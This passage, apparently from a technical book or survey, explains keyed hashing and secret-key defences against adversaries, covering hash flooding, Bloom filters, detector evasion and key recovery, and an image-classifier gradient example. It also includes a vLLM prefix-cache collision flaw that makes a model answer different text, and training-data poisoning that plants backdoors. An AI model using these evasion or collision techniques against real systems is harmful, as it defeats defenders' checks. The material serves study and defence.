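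The same method, now known as hash flooding, also disabled a detector. Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions, used a hash table to record which ports each address had contacted. Its hash function combined the address and port with XOR, a bitwise operation that is trivial to reverse. Attack traffic of 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem can carry, made Bro drop 71% of its packets. The attackers didn't have to evade Bro's detection rules, because Bro never applied them to the dropped packets.

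Switching to a stronger public hash function doesn't solve the problem. The web cache Squid used MD5, which was designed for cryptography, but kept only 13 bits of the result, enough for 8,192 buckets. An attacker can hash invented web addresses offline until enough of them share a bucket, which takes about 8,192 attempts per address. The attack slowed Squid only modestly, from 10.6 to 14.6 minutes for 143,000 addresses. In one mode, Squid also hashed a counter that outsiders could not easily predict, which acted as an accidental key. Crosby and Wallach found that a single network message would switch Squid to a mode that left the counter out.

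### Secret hash functions and what they leak

Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, in which the program draws a secret key when it starts. Any two different strings then collide under only a small fraction of keys. A simple example treats a message as a list of numbers m₀, m₁, … and computes

H(m) = m₀k₀ + m₁k₁ + …,

where k₀, k₁, … is the key.

Aumasson and Bernstein (2012) pointed out in *SipHash* that a working hash table leaks information about the key, which undermines this guarantee. If an attacker knows that the table contains the string m and looks up another string, the lookup takes slightly longer when the two share a bucket, because the program then has to compare them. The attacker can measure this difference despite the noise by repeating each query, and will find a colliding string after about ℓ guesses.

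With a linear hash function, an attacker who finds one collision can construct many more. Suppose there are eight buckets and the secret key is (3, 5). The message (1, 2) has hash 3×1 + 5×2 = 13, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 8. The message (4, 5) has hash 37, which also leaves remainder 5. The attacker sees only that the two messages collide, and subtracts one from the other to get (3, 3). Adding any multiple of (3, 3) to the original message gives another collision. For example, (7, 8) has hash 61, which again leaves remainder 5. After enough independent collisions, the attacker can use linear algebra to solve for the key modulo the number of buckets.

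Aumasson and Bernstein therefore proposed using a pseudorandom function (PRF), and designed SipHash, which is fast on short strings. It takes a 128-bit key and produces a 64-bit output. It mixes the key into four 64-bit words, then reads the message eight bytes at a time, scrambling the words with additions, rotations and XORs after each read. If SipHash is as strong as its designers believe, an attacker who sees the bucket numbers of many chosen strings still can't predict the bucket of a new one. On one AMD processor, hashing 16 bytes took 141 cycles, compared with 126 for a popular hash function that had no security goal and 600 for MD5. In *SipHash*, a page of the Linux kernel's documentation, Donenfeld describes it as a replacement for some uses of the kernel's older hash functions.

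An attacker who learns bucket numbers can still find strings that collide, but each one takes about ℓ guesses. Aumasson and Bernstein calculate that the number of colliding strings grows at most with the square root of the number sent. A million strings would give the attacker about a thousand in one bucket, whereas all million could collide against a public hash function.

A hash function with a long secret key is not necessarily a pseudorandom function. In 2012 Python introduced an option that added a random 128-bit key to its string hashing, and Aumasson and Bernstein recovered the whole key from two outputs.

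Programs can also defend against hash flooding without a key. A red-black tree, which rearranges itself as it grows, can store 90,000 strings with at most about 33 comparisons for each, whatever order an attacker submits them in. Programmers generally prefer hash tables because they consider them simpler and faster. A key lets them keep that convenience, but it is not the only defence. Another option is to limit the length of each list in the hash table. Bernstein's DNS cache stopped searching a list after 100 entries, which is acceptable for a cache but not for a program that must keep everything it receives.

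### Three jobs for a hash

Programs often use a hash to name a piece of content, and treat two files with the same hash as the same file. This requires collision resistance, meaning that nobody can find two different inputs with the same output, even though everyone can compute the function. SHA-256 is a public function that needs no key. Its outputs are 256 bits long, so the best general method of finding a collision takes about 2^128 attempts.

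Unpredictable placement is a different requirement from collision resistance. A bucket number may have only 20 bits, so collisions are plentiful, and anyone who can compute the function can find them. The program must use a key so that an attacker can't predict where an item will go. SipHash uses a key in this way, although Aumasson and Bernstein state that it is not collision-resistant. Someone who has the key could find two messages with the same 64-bit output in about 2^32 attempts.

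A program needs a message authentication code (MAC) to show where a file came from. A SHA-256 hash stored next to a file can reveal accidental damage, but an attacker who replaces the file can compute and store a new hash. A PRF can provide both unpredictable placement and proof of origin if its output is long enough for each purpose. With 1,024 buckets, a bucket number is long enough to place an item but too short to serve as a tag, because a forger would guess it once in every 1,024 attempts on average.

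### How a Bloom filter works

A Bloom filter represents a set in much less memory than a full list, but with some errors. It starts as a row of m bits, all 0, with k hash functions that each turn an item into a position in the row. To add an item, the program sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To look one up, it checks the bits at the item's k positions and returns "yes" if all of them are 1 and "no" otherwise.

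For example, a Bloom filter might have 12 bits and two hash functions. Adding "cat" sets bits 2 and 7, and adding "dog" sets bits 7 and 10. If "bird" maps to bits 2 and 10, a lookup for it returns "yes" even though nobody added it, which is a false positive. The filter never returns a false negative, because no bit goes back to 0.

After the program has added n items, a given bit is still 0 with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), or about e^(−kn/m). A new item is a false positive if all k of its bits are 1, which happens with probability of about

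ε ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

For a million web addresses, 10 million bits and seven hash functions, the false positive rate is about (1 − e^(−0.7))^7 = 0.503^7, or 0.008, so the filter wrongly matches about one new address in 122. It takes up 1.25 megabytes, while a full list at 50 bytes per address would take 50 megabytes.

This calculation assumes that nobody chose the new item with the hash functions in mind. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, consider an email system that keeps its approved senders in a Bloom filter and marks all other mail as spam. A spammer can open email accounts, send mail from them to another account they control, and see which messages get through. The spammer hopes to learn enough from a few such trials to predict many other addresses that the filter will wrongly accept. If the hash functions and the list of senders are public, the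 spammer can skip the trials and search offline, finding a usable address about once in every 122 attempts.

### Why a small filter needs a key

Naor and Yogev define security with a game. The attacker chooses the set S, and the defender builds a filter for it using secret randomness. The attacker then makes up to t queries, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers, and finally names an item that is not in S and that it has not queried. The filter is resilient if this item is a false positive with probability at most ε, whatever the attacker's strategy.

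Naor and Yogev prove that any Bloom filter can be made resilient by adding a secret permutation. The defender draws a key for a pseudorandom permutation, which is like a PRF except that no two inputs share an output. The program applies the permutation to every item before adding it or looking it up. The filter otherwise works as before, but it needs one extra evaluation per lookup and enough memory for the key. They report that their version, using the encryption instructions built into modern processors, was essentially as fast as insecure filters.

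If the permutation were truly random, a new item would go to a random unused value whatever the attacker had asked before, so the earlier answers would not help the attacker choose it. The chance of a false positive would therefore be the same as for an item chosen before the defender built the filter. As in the random audit, using the real permutation changes this chance only negligibly. Only the key has to be secret, so the defender could publish all the filter's bits without helping the attacker.

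Naor and Yogev also prove a converse, which is rarer in this subject. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient attacker can defeat every Bloom filter that is meaningfully smaller than a full list. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and PRFs and most other cryptographic tools depend on them.

The attacker first queries the filter on many random items and records the answers. If one-way functions don't exist, the attacker can invert the easy computation that builds the filter and answers queries, and so find a set and random choices that would have produced the same answers. This reconstruction may differ from the real filter, but a standard result in learning theory shows that, with enough random examples, any reconstruction that fits them all will agree with the real filter on most other items. The attacker can then search the reconstruction offline for false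 positives, most of which will also be false positives for the real filter.

For a filter of m bits holding n items, the attack needs on the order of m/ε₀ questions, where ε₀ = 2^(−m/n) is the lowest error rate that the memory allows. For the filter of web addresses above, that is around 10 billion questions. Randomising the answers doesn't remove the need for one-way functions. Naor and Yogev extend the proof to filters that randomise their answers or rewrite their memory after every question, including those that use differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the stored data.

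For two-sample tests, a better public test could sometimes replace a secret key. The proof rules that out for filters, which can avoid cryptography only by storing the whole list or limiting the number of questions. A filter with on the order of n log(1/ε) + t bits can resist t questions from an attacker with unlimited computing power, so its memory has to grow with the number of questions.

### Learned Bloom filters

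A learned Bloom filter saves memory by using a model that predicts whether an item belongs to a set. Malicious web addresses, for example, share features that a model can recognise. The model gives each item a score, and the program answers "yes" immediately if the score is at least a threshold τ. Otherwise, it consults a backup Bloom filter, which holds the set members that the model misses. Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024), in *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters*, mention that the games company Roblox cut the cost of some database queries by 25% with such filters.

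Adding a secret permutation to the backup filter doesn't protect this design, because an item with a high score never reaches the backup. An attacker who finds one false positive can probably find more by making small changes to it, since a model tends to give similar items similar scores. Almashaqbeh and colleagues describe an earlier attack that alters harmless web addresses in ways the model associates with malicious ones, such as removing the "s" from "https".

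In the main design, PRP-LBF, the model only selects which of two Bloom filters to check and can no longer accept an item by itself. Filter A holds the members of the set that score at least τ, filter B holds the rest, and each has its own secret permutation. Whatever an attacker does to the model, an item outside the set must still pass one of the keyed filters to become a false positive.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues prove that an attacker's chance of finding a new false positive exceeds the weaker filter's error rate by at most a negligible amount. The attacker may choose every query and inspect the model and both filters, but not the keys. The result holds even if the attacker poisoned the model's training data, because the proof doesn't assume the model is accurate.

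The memory the design needs depends on the size of filter A. One of their theorems gives a total of m + m_C + 2λ bits, where m is the size of the original learned filter, m_C is the part of it used for the backup, and λ is the length of a key. This total makes filter A as large as the backup, which is too small if the model is good. Suppose the model recognises 900,000 of a million addresses, and the backup uses a million bits for the other 100,000. If filter A also has a million bits, it has about 1.1 bits for each of its 900,000 addresses. By the lower bound that Naor and Yogev quote, its error rate is then at least 2^(−1.1), or about 46%, and an attacker can send every query to it.

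Elsewhere, Almashaqbeh and colleagues put the extra memory on the order of n log(1/ε) + λ bits. This figure is safer, but a single keyed Bloom filter for the whole set needs about the same amount. The model therefore takes up memory without improving the guarantee against an attacker who controls every query.

The model can still help when most queries are honest. Suppose 2% of ordinary non-members score above the threshold and go to filter A, which has a false positive rate of 10%, while the rest go to filter B, which has a rate of 0.5%. Honest queries then produce false positives at a rate of 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 0.7%. An attacker who targets filter A gets a rate of 10%. If a tenth of all queries are hostile, the overall rate is about 1.6%. The designer has to estimate the share of hostile traffic before choosing the filter sizes.

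The game requires the attacker to name an item every time, so a filter could pass even if it occasionally got stuck answering "yes" to everything, a failure that a real attacker would wait for. Naor and Oved define a stricter game in which the attacker may bet or pass, gaining 1/ε for a correct bet and losing 1/(1 − ε) for a wrong one, so that blind guessing earns nothing on average. Almashaqbeh and colleagues prove that a different design, which stores short PRF outputs in tables, is secure in this stricter game. Nobody has proved this for the simple secret permutation.

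### Feature hashing

A spam filter can learn a weight for each word, add up the weights of the words in an email, and reject the email if the total is too high. With feature hashing, it doesn't need to store a dictionary of words. A hash function assigns each word to one of, say, a million positions and gives it a sign, +1 or −1, and the filter learns one weight per position. Words that share a position share a weight, but this does little harm on average because collisions are spread at random and the signs make the resulting errors tend to cancel.

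If the hash function is public, a spammer can look for invented words that share a position with words common in honest email. A secret key prevents this offline search, but the spammer can still search by querying the filter. If the filter reports its score, the spammer can add one invented word at a time to an email and see how the score changes. Suppose one invented word in 20 lowers the score by at least 0.5. After 400 attempts the spammer has about 20 such words, and adding them all to the next email lowers its score by at least 10. The spammer can do this without knowing the key or the position of any word. If the filter reveals only its verdict, the spammer can start with a barely rejected email and note which added words get it accepted.

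A dictionary of words from the training data would stop this attack without a key, because the filter could ignore every word that isn't in the dictionary. The dictionary uses more memory, and the spammer can still add real words that are typical of legitimate email.

### Why a sketch fails when a Bloom filter survives

A count sketch estimates how often each item has occurred without keeping a counter for every item. It might have five rows of 1,000 counters. In each row, hash functions assign each item a counter and a sign (+1 or −1), and the program adds the sign to the counter whenever the item occurs. To estimate an item's count, the program multiplies the item's counter in each row by its sign in that row, then takes the median of the five results.

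Other items that share the counter are as likely to raise the result as to lower it. If 10 million different items occur once each, about 10,000 of them share any given counter, and the typical error in one row is √10,000, or 100. The typical error of the median is about 54.

Suppose a service runs each uploaded file through such a sketch with the same secret key and reports the estimate for x. An attacker uploads 200 files, each with 100,000 new items and no x, and keeps the roughly 100 files whose estimate is above zero. The estimate is the median of five rows, so it is positive only if at least three rows are. Each row in a kept file is therefore positive with a probability of about 11/16 instead of 1/2, which raises its average error to about +3 per file. When the attacker combines the kept files into one, these errors add up to an estimate of about 300 for x, more than five times the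 usual error, even though x is in none of the files.

The attack works even if the hash function is a perfect PRF, because the attacker can build a new input to the sketch from old items, and earlier answers have already revealed a little about where each of those items goes. In the Bloom filter game, the attacker has to name a new item, and earlier answers contain no information about where it will go.

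Naor and Yogev cite a much broader 2013 result by Hardt and Woodruff about linear sketches, which multiply the data by a fixed table of numbers. Count sketches and feature hashing are both linear sketches. Hardt and Woodruff proved that no linear sketch can keep estimating the length of a vector, even to within a large constant factor, once an attacker has chosen a polynomial number of inputs based on earlier estimates. The attack is therefore efficient, and a better hash function would not prevent it.

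Using a fresh key for each file would stop the attack on the counting service, because what the attacker learned from one file would not apply to the next. Changing keys is harder with feature hashing, because the learned weights are tied to particular positions, so a new key would require retraining.

Some counting methods use no randomness, so an attacker has none to discover. The Misra–Gries method keeps a fixed number of counters, each labelled with an item. When an item without a counter arrives and no counter is free, the method lowers every counter by one. With 5,000 counters and 10 million arrivals, it undercounts any item by less than 2,000, whatever the order of arrival. This bound is far larger than the count sketch's usual error of 54, but no sequence of queries can push the error above it.

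### The prefix cache in vLLM

vLLM is a widely used program for running language models. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, a word or part of a word, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, so vLLM can save the results for that text and reuse them. This store is called the prefix cache. vLLM divides prompts into blocks of tokens and uses a hash to recognise blocks it has already processed.

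A hash collision does more harm in a prompt cache than in a hash table. A hash table compares the strings themselves when two share a bucket, so a collision slows the lookup but doesn't change the answer. If a cache treats equal hashes as proof of equal text, a collision gives one user results computed from another user's prompt.

OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, describes how this could happen. vLLM computed its hashes with Python's built-in hash function, which is designed for speed in hash tables, not for collision resistance. The hashed data could include None, Python's object for a missing value. Before version 3.12, Python usually derived the hash of None from its memory address, which could change each time the program started. Python 3.12 made the hash constant, which removed what had been an accidental key for vLLM, much like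 Squid's counter.

An attacker who knew a prompt in use could then look for a different prompt with the same hash and submit it first. When the real prompt arrived, vLLM would reuse the results cached for the attacker's prompt, and the model would respond as if it had received different text.

OSV lists the flaw's severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, because the attack is complex, requires an account and some action by another user, and causes only a limited loss of integrity. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, the US government's record of the flaw, classifies it as improper validation of an integrity check value and gives no separate severity score. The low score seems reasonable for a flaw that nobody appears to have exploited, though it measures general technical impact rather than what a particular model might do with the wrong instructions.

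The vLLM developers fixed the flaw in version 0.7.2. A program can make a cache like this safe in two ways. It can draw a secret key at startup and use it in a PRF with long outputs, so that outsiders can't compute collisions in advance. Or it can use SHA-256 without a key, since nobody knows how to find two prompts with the same full output. Unkeyed SHA-256 is easier to maintain, because nobody has to remember to keep a value unpredictable.

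A month later, a related entry appeared for AIBrix, a system for running vLLM across many machines. OSV's *CVE-2025-1953* (2025) traces the flaw to insufficiently random values in the hashing code of AIBrix 0.2.0's prefix cache. The entry describes an attack as difficult, with at most a small loss of confidentiality, and recommends upgrading to version 0.3.0.

### Tags on training records and model files

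A cache can discard its contents and start again, but training data and model files may sit in storage for months, where many people and programs may have access to them. A MAC lets the training job check that each record is the one the collector tagged. Aumasson and Bernstein measured SipHash at just under two cycles per byte on long messages. At that speed, a 3.6 GHz processor could check a 100-gigabyte model file in about a minute. SipHash tags are only eight bytes long, so an attacker who tries 2^s tags at random succeeds with probability 2^(s−64). For files that must stay safe for years, a longer tag, such as HMAC-SHA-256 produces, gives a larger security margin.

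The tag has to cover everything that affects training. If it covers an image but not its label, an attacker with access to storage can change the label and leave the tag valid. If it covers both but not the name and version of the dataset, the attacker can restore an old record that the builder had removed. Tagging each record separately also doesn't reveal missing records. An attacker could delete every picture of a stop sign at night, and the remaining tags would still be valid. The collector can make such deletions detectable by also tagging a complete list of the records.

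Anyone who can check a MAC can also create one, because both tasks use the same key. This is fine when the collector and the training job belong to the same organisation, but a company that publishes a model can't give the key to every user. It can instead create a digital signature with a private key, which anyone can check with the public key. If users can get the file's SHA-256 hash from a source they trust, they only need to compare it with the hash of their copy, which requires no secret.

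A valid tag or signature doesn't show that a file was good to begin with. If a poisoned dataset gives a model a backdoor, the builder's tag on the file confirms only that users have received the same backdoored model that the builder tagged.

The meaning of a tag depends on when the builder applies it. Tags made by a sensor at capture protect records for the longest time. A tag applied after a human review or a statistical test shows that the record has not changed since it passed, so the training job doesn't have to repeat the inspection. However, a record that passed by mistake also gets a valid tag, and if the builder later finds a better test, the old records have to go through it even if their tags are valid.

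## Anomaly detectors trained with a secret key

Strangers who send requests to a web server have no key for computing a MAC, so the server has to judge each request by its content. An anomaly detector can do this by learning what normal data look like and raising an alarm when new data differ too much. It can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. But ordinary web traffic isn't secret, so an attacker can often train a copy of the detector and adjust an attack until the copy raises no alarm.

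### Making an attack look like ordinary traffic

Security researchers call this kind of evasion a mimicry attack. It works because only part of an attack has to take a particular form, and the attacker can choose the rest freely.

Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection*, built a simple detector for web traffic and then tried to fool it. The detector splits the traffic into words at 20 delimiters, including the space, the slash and the full stop, and cuts off any word at 16 bytes. In training, it stores every word it finds in 96 hours of traffic that an attack scanner has already screened. It then scores each packet, the unit in which data cross a network, by the formula

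score = new words / all words,

expressed as a percentage. Most packets in a week of normal traffic scored below 10. Mrdovic and Perunicic also ran 15 attacks against the detector, and no attack packet scored below 55. An alarm threshold of 20 would have caught every attack, at the price of one to ten false alarms a day.

Four of the attacks exploited the same flaw in the Apache web server. Their packets contained six stretches of random characters, which the detector counted as new words. Mrdovic and Perunicic replaced the random characters with "GET" and "HTTP", which occur in nearly all web traffic, and put full stops between them because the full stop was a delimiter. The attack remained valid, but the scores fell from between 76 and 79 to between 45 and 59, which is still well above the threshold. They changed only the filler, though, and an attacker could also try to re-encode the harmful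 part.

### Secret word boundaries

The 20 delimiters suit web traffic because they split it into meaningful words, but the detector only needs to split legitimate traffic the same way every time. Mrdovic and Perunicic therefore chose the delimiters at random, treated them as a secret key, and retrained the detector on the same traffic.

One of the random sets of delimiters included the letter E but not the full stop. Under that key, "GET.GET" breaks into "G", "T.G" and "T". Legitimate traffic would hardly ever contain the word "T.G", so the disguise made the attack more conspicuous.

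| Delimiters | Words learned | Normal packets scoring above 20 | Lowest score of any attack packet | Apache attacks, original filler | Apache attacks, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 public | 33,000 | 1 to 10 a day | 55 | 76–79 | 45–59 |
| 20 secret | 42,000 | 20 in total | 55 | 55–67 | 62–68 |
| 15 secret | 50,000 | 31 in total | 56 | 68–78 | 74–84 |

With secret delimiters, the detector had to store up to 50% more words, but it still separated attacks from normal traffic by a wide margin, and false alarms stayed at a similar level. *KIDS* (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010) developed the idea into a keyed intrusion detection system that also models which words follow which.

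The test of the disguise is much weaker than the test of detection. It shows that an attack written for the public delimiters fails against secret ones, but nobody in the experiment tried to discover the secret delimiters.

### A general recipe for keyed learning

Secret delimiters change only how a detector splits text. In *Defacement Detection with Passive Adversaries*, Bergadano, Carretto and colleagues (2019) apply a key to all of training, which they call keyed learning.

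Ordinary supervised learning starts with a set S of examples, each an input x with its correct label y, and a set H of candidate classifiers. A loss function g measures how wrong each answer is, and a bias term J penalises classifiers that the designer considers less plausible, usually the more complicated ones. The learner picks

f′ = the f in H that minimises Σ g(f(x), y) + J(f),

where the sum runs over the examples in S. Keyed learning has the same form and the same loss function, but a secret key k determines the set of candidate classifiers, the examples used and the bias term:

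f′ = the f in H_k that minimises Σ g(f(x), y) + J_k(f),

where the sum now runs over a subset S_k of the examples. The key can restrict H in many ways, for instance by switching off some of the features a classifier may use or by limiting the depth of a decision tree.

Such choices use up a key quickly. If a detector has 30 features, five of which take a six-bit setting, and 2,000 training examples, the learner needs 30 + 30 + 2,000 = 2,060 secret bits. Bergadano and colleagues start with a 128-bit key and stretch it with HMAC. They take a seed A₀, which can be public, and compute

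Aᵢ = HMAC(k, Aᵢ₋₁)

for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The stream of secret bits is

HMAC(k, A₁ ‖ seed) ‖ HMAC(k, A₂ ‖ seed) ‖ …,

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If each HMAC output has 256 bits, nine of them are enough for this detector. The program reads the stream from left to right, taking one bit to switch each feature on or off, further bits for the feature's setting if it has one, and then one bit for each training example.

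The stretched stream looks random to anyone without the key, but only 2^128 streams are possible. The effective key space may be far smaller, because many keys can produce classifiers that behave alike. Bergadano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with plenty of data might learn a close copy of the classifier without the key.

A detector's accuracy limits how much its key can hide. When two detectors disagree about an input, one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on at most 1% of ordinary inputs, they disagree on at most 2%. An attacker who trains an equally accurate detector, with any key or none, can therefore predict at least 98% of the secret detector's verdicts on ordinary inputs. Attacks are not ordinary inputs, so the detectors may still disagree about those, but a defender can't tell from good test results whether they do.

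### What the attacker can see and wants to achieve

The weakest attacker only watches, and may have some of the training inputs, perhaps with their correct labels, or may see which live inputs set off an alarm. A stronger attacker chooses inputs and sees the detector's verdict on each. An attacker who can alter the training data is stronger still, but keyed learning is not meant to stop such poisoning.

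The easiest goal is to find one harmful input that the detector accepts, which is known as misclassification mining. A more ambitious attacker wants classifier disclosure, which means building a copy f″ of the detector that rarely differs from it. For a set T of relevant inputs and a small number ε, the condition is

Σ g(f′(x), f″(x)) < ε|T|,

where the sum runs over T and |T| is its size. With yes-or-no verdicts, the copy must disagree with the original on less than a fraction ε of the inputs.

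Recovering the key is the attacker's hardest goal. An attacker with the key can usually retrain the detector and get a close copy, but other random choices in training may prevent this. A close enough copy lets the attacker search offline for harmful inputs that pass. But the attacker doesn't need the key or a copy if a few trials turn up an input that works. A detector can therefore be easy to evade even if its key is too long to guess.

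### How feedback reveals the delimiters

The random set of 20 delimiters was drawn from a range of 119 characters, which allows about 2.5 × 10²² different sets, far too many to try one by one. But Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, found that the key is extremely simple to recover if the attacker can send requests to KIDS and get feedback on them. Their attacks, presented for two settings, needed only a small number of queries.

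The 2008 detector's scoring rule shows why a few queries can be enough. The attacker copies a request from ordinary traffic, which scores close to zero under every key because the detector learned its words from similar requests. The attacker then adds a short nonsense string, such as "zqxjkw", to the end. If the detector splits this new request into ten words, only the last is new, so the score is 10%.

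Next, the attacker inserts a test character in the middle of the nonsense. If the character is not a delimiter, the nonsense is still part of one new word, and the score stays at 10%. If it is a delimiter, the request now has two new words out of 11, and the score rises to 18%. Each request tests one character, so testing all 119 takes 120 requests, including the one without a test character. A few more requests with different nonsense cover the case where one of the nonsense letters is itself a delimiter.

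An attacker who sees only whether the detector raises an alarm can do nearly as well. The attacker corrupts a long ordinary request a little at a time until the alarm goes off, then undoes the last change. Suppose the request now has four new words out of 21, or 19%, just under a threshold of 20%. Inserting a delimiter into one of the new words gives five out of 22, or 23%, and sets off the alarm. Inserting any other character leaves the score at 19%. After the initial adjustment, the attacker again needs one request per character.

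The huge number of possible keys gives no protection here because the attacker can test the key one character at a time. A password form that revealed which characters were correct would have the same flaw. A pseudorandom function (PRF) doesn't have this flaw, but avoiding it in an anomaly detector is hard because a useful score must change gradually as a request becomes more unusual.

Changing the key frequently doesn't help much either. Mrdovic and Perunicic estimate that relearning the words with new delimiters takes only minutes if the defender has kept a record of normal traffic. But an attacker who sends one request a second can test all the characters in two minutes. The defender gains more by withholding feedback from the attacker. An outsider learns little from a single request if the detector only alerts staff, but a detector that blocks suspicious requests immediately shows the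 attacker whether each one was flagged.

Once the attacker has found the delimiters, which takes only about 120 extra requests, the keyed detector is no better than the public one. The attacker can again fill the free parts of an attack with learned words.

### Anagram and its secret mask

Anagram, a detector published in 2006, learns overlapping byte sequences of fixed length instead of words. It scores each packet by the share of its sequences that are new. To make evasion harder, its designers proposed a secret mask that determines how the detector processes each packet.

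*Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) reports an efficient algorithm that recovers the mask if the attacker can send chosen inputs for a short time. It also reports that an attacker who knows the mask can evade Anagram more easily than if there were no mask. By contrast, a defender whose secret delimiters are discovered is no worse off than without them.

For example, suppose a simplified mask divides the bytes of a packet into two groups, and the detector looks at three-letter sequences within each group. The attack requires the letters "tihn" in a row. Without a mask, the packet has to contain the unusual sequences "tih" and "ihn", whatever filler surrounds them.

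Now suppose the mask puts the odd-numbered letters in one group and the even-numbered letters in the other. An attacker who knows this can send "ortihnegrs". The detector checks the odd letters, "other", separately from the even letters, "rings", so every sequence it checks is common in English. It misses the unusual sequence "tihn" because the mask splits those letters between the two groups.

An attacker who doesn't know the mask can't choose the filler this way, but can find the mask with a simple series of packets. A run of zeros looks the same under any mask, so if normal traffic contains such runs, a packet of 100 zeros has a score of zero. The attacker replaces two neighbouring zeros with bytes that are rare in normal traffic. This creates six new sequences (three for each byte) if the two positions are in different groups, but only four if they are in the same group, because some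 sequences then contain both bytes. After small corrections for pairs near the ends of the packet, the attacker can tell from the score which case applies. After testing all 99 neighbouring pairs, the attacker knows the whole mask.

*Randomized anagram revisited* also discusses a simple countermeasure to the attacks it presents. But any mask that stops the detector from comparing some bytes with their neighbours can make it miss attacks that stand out only in those comparisons, even while the mask stays secret.

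### The cost of ignoring features

Keyed learning has the same drawback when the key switches features off. Suppose a website wants to distinguish people from robots by the number of pages a visitor opens and the length of the visit in seconds, both between 0 and 100. Robots average more than one page per second, and people average less. A public detector that compares the two numbers makes no mistakes, and an attacker gains nothing by knowing how it works.

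Suppose a secret key chooses only one of the two features for the detector to use. If it chooses pages, the detector's best rule is to flag visitors who open more than 50. If visits are spread evenly over all combinations of pages and seconds, this rule misses a quarter of the robots, such as one that opens 40 pages in 25 seconds, and flags a quarter of the people. If the key chooses seconds, the detector flags visits shorter than 50 seconds and instead misses a robot that opens 75 pages in 60 seconds.

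No robot can pass both versions, so an attacker who doesn't know the key has to guess which one to try. But there are only two, so if the first attempt fails, the second will succeed. The key has made the detector less predictable but much worse.

With more features, the attacker's chance depends on how many of them show something unusual. If the key switches each feature on with probability 1/2, and an attack stands out in r features, the detector ignores all r with probability 2^(−r), which is 1/2 for one feature and 1/8 for three. An unkeyed detector that uses every feature would at least take them into account. Because the key stays fixed, an attack that gets through once will also keep getting through until the defender retrains.

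The defender could leave out fewer features, but this makes the detector easier to copy. If the key removes one feature out of 30, there are only 30 keys, so the attacker can train a detector with each and look for an attack that passes them all.

Bergadano and colleagues recognise that a random key may select a poor set of features. They suggest testing each trained classifier on held-out data and drawing a new key if the classifier does badly, though they warn that this takes computation and may not find a good key quickly. Once the weak classifiers are discarded, the remaining ones also agree with each other more often on ordinary inputs.

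Ignoring features is worthwhile only if an attacker could exploit the full set. In the word detector, for example, the attacker could offset suspicious words by adding familiar ones. Keeping the selected features secret may make this harder, but whether it helps more than it hurts depends on the data and needs testing.

### A year of watching a website

Bergadano and colleagues tried their method on website defacement, in which an intruder replaces or alters a site's pages. Their system downloads pages and compares them with examples of normal and defaced content. It combines a keyed classifier with fixed public tests, such as checking whether the company logo is in the right place.

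The key also determines when the system checks each page. An HMAC value selects the next page from a list in which important pages appear more often, and a second keyed calculation sets a random delay. An intruder therefore can't time a defacement to fall between two checks. This use of the key is similar to a random audit and doesn't remove any features from the classifier. A defacement may still stay online until the next check.

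In the main trial, the system monitored about 260 pages on the website of a large manufacturing company. During the first four months, while developers were building and launching the site, it recorded 975 warnings and critical events, 72 of which led to notifications. Over eight later months, when the site was stable, it recorded eight events and sent two notifications. The company could therefore run the system without overwhelming its security staff.

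No defacement occurred during the year and the researchers did not simulate an attacker on the live site, so the trial did not test detection. They measured it separately by monitoring ten pages of a newspaper website and substituting defaced pages for the real ones. Over three days, the full system missed one of 150 defacements and raised ten false alarms. The learned classifier alone raised no false alarms but missed 18%. Most of the drop in missed defacements, from 18% to under 1%, must have come from combining the classifier with the public tests, which need no key.

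They then tested the learned classifier, which used the key only to select features, against an attacker with the same training data as the defender. When the attacker also had the key, they trained a similar classifier and submitted defaced pages that it labelled as normal. The real classifier missed 88% of these pages, compared with 25% when the attacker did not have the key. About 11% of its alarms were false in both cases.

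The gap between 88% and 25% overstates what the key achieved. The simulated attacker without the key chose defaced pages at random, so 25% is the rate at which the classifier misses defacements that nobody selected to fool it. A more determined attacker could draw a few hundred keys, train a classifier with each, and submit the page that most of them accept. This would work more often than a random choice if the classifiers share weaknesses. Bergadano and colleagues didn't test such an attacker, and they leave open whether someone could predict the classifier without trying every key. The experiment also didn't include a detector trained on all the features, so it's unclear how much of the 25% miss rate was due to the key.

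Defacement nonetheless suits a keyed detector, because an attacker can test an input only by defacing the site. Bergadano and colleagues point out that once the owner detects one attempt, the owner will fix the hole that let the intruder in. The intruder may therefore get only one guess. Someone probing a detector for web requests can easily send 120 unusual but harmless requests, unless the defender blocks the sender after the first few alarms.

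## Image classifiers protected by a secret transformation

An attacker with a copy of an image classifier can calculate how each pixel affects the answer from the model's parameters, without probing it. The attacker can then change the pixels to cause a wrong answer. Several research groups have tried to disrupt this calculation by applying a secret transformation to every image before it reaches the classifier.

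### How gradients lead to adversarial examples

A classifier gives every label a score and returns the label with the highest one. During training, a program computes a loss, a number that grows as the score of the correct label gets worse, and finds how quickly the loss changes with each parameter. This list of rates is a gradient. An attacker can run the same calculation with the parameters held fixed, to find how quickly the loss changes with each pixel. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that

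maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier and L is the loss. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common limit is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale, which is hard to notice.

Suppose the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each number up or down by 8/255 at random typically changes the score by about 0.017, because the effects mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every number with a positive weight and raise every number with a negative one by the same amount, which reduces the score by 0.96, about 55 times as much.

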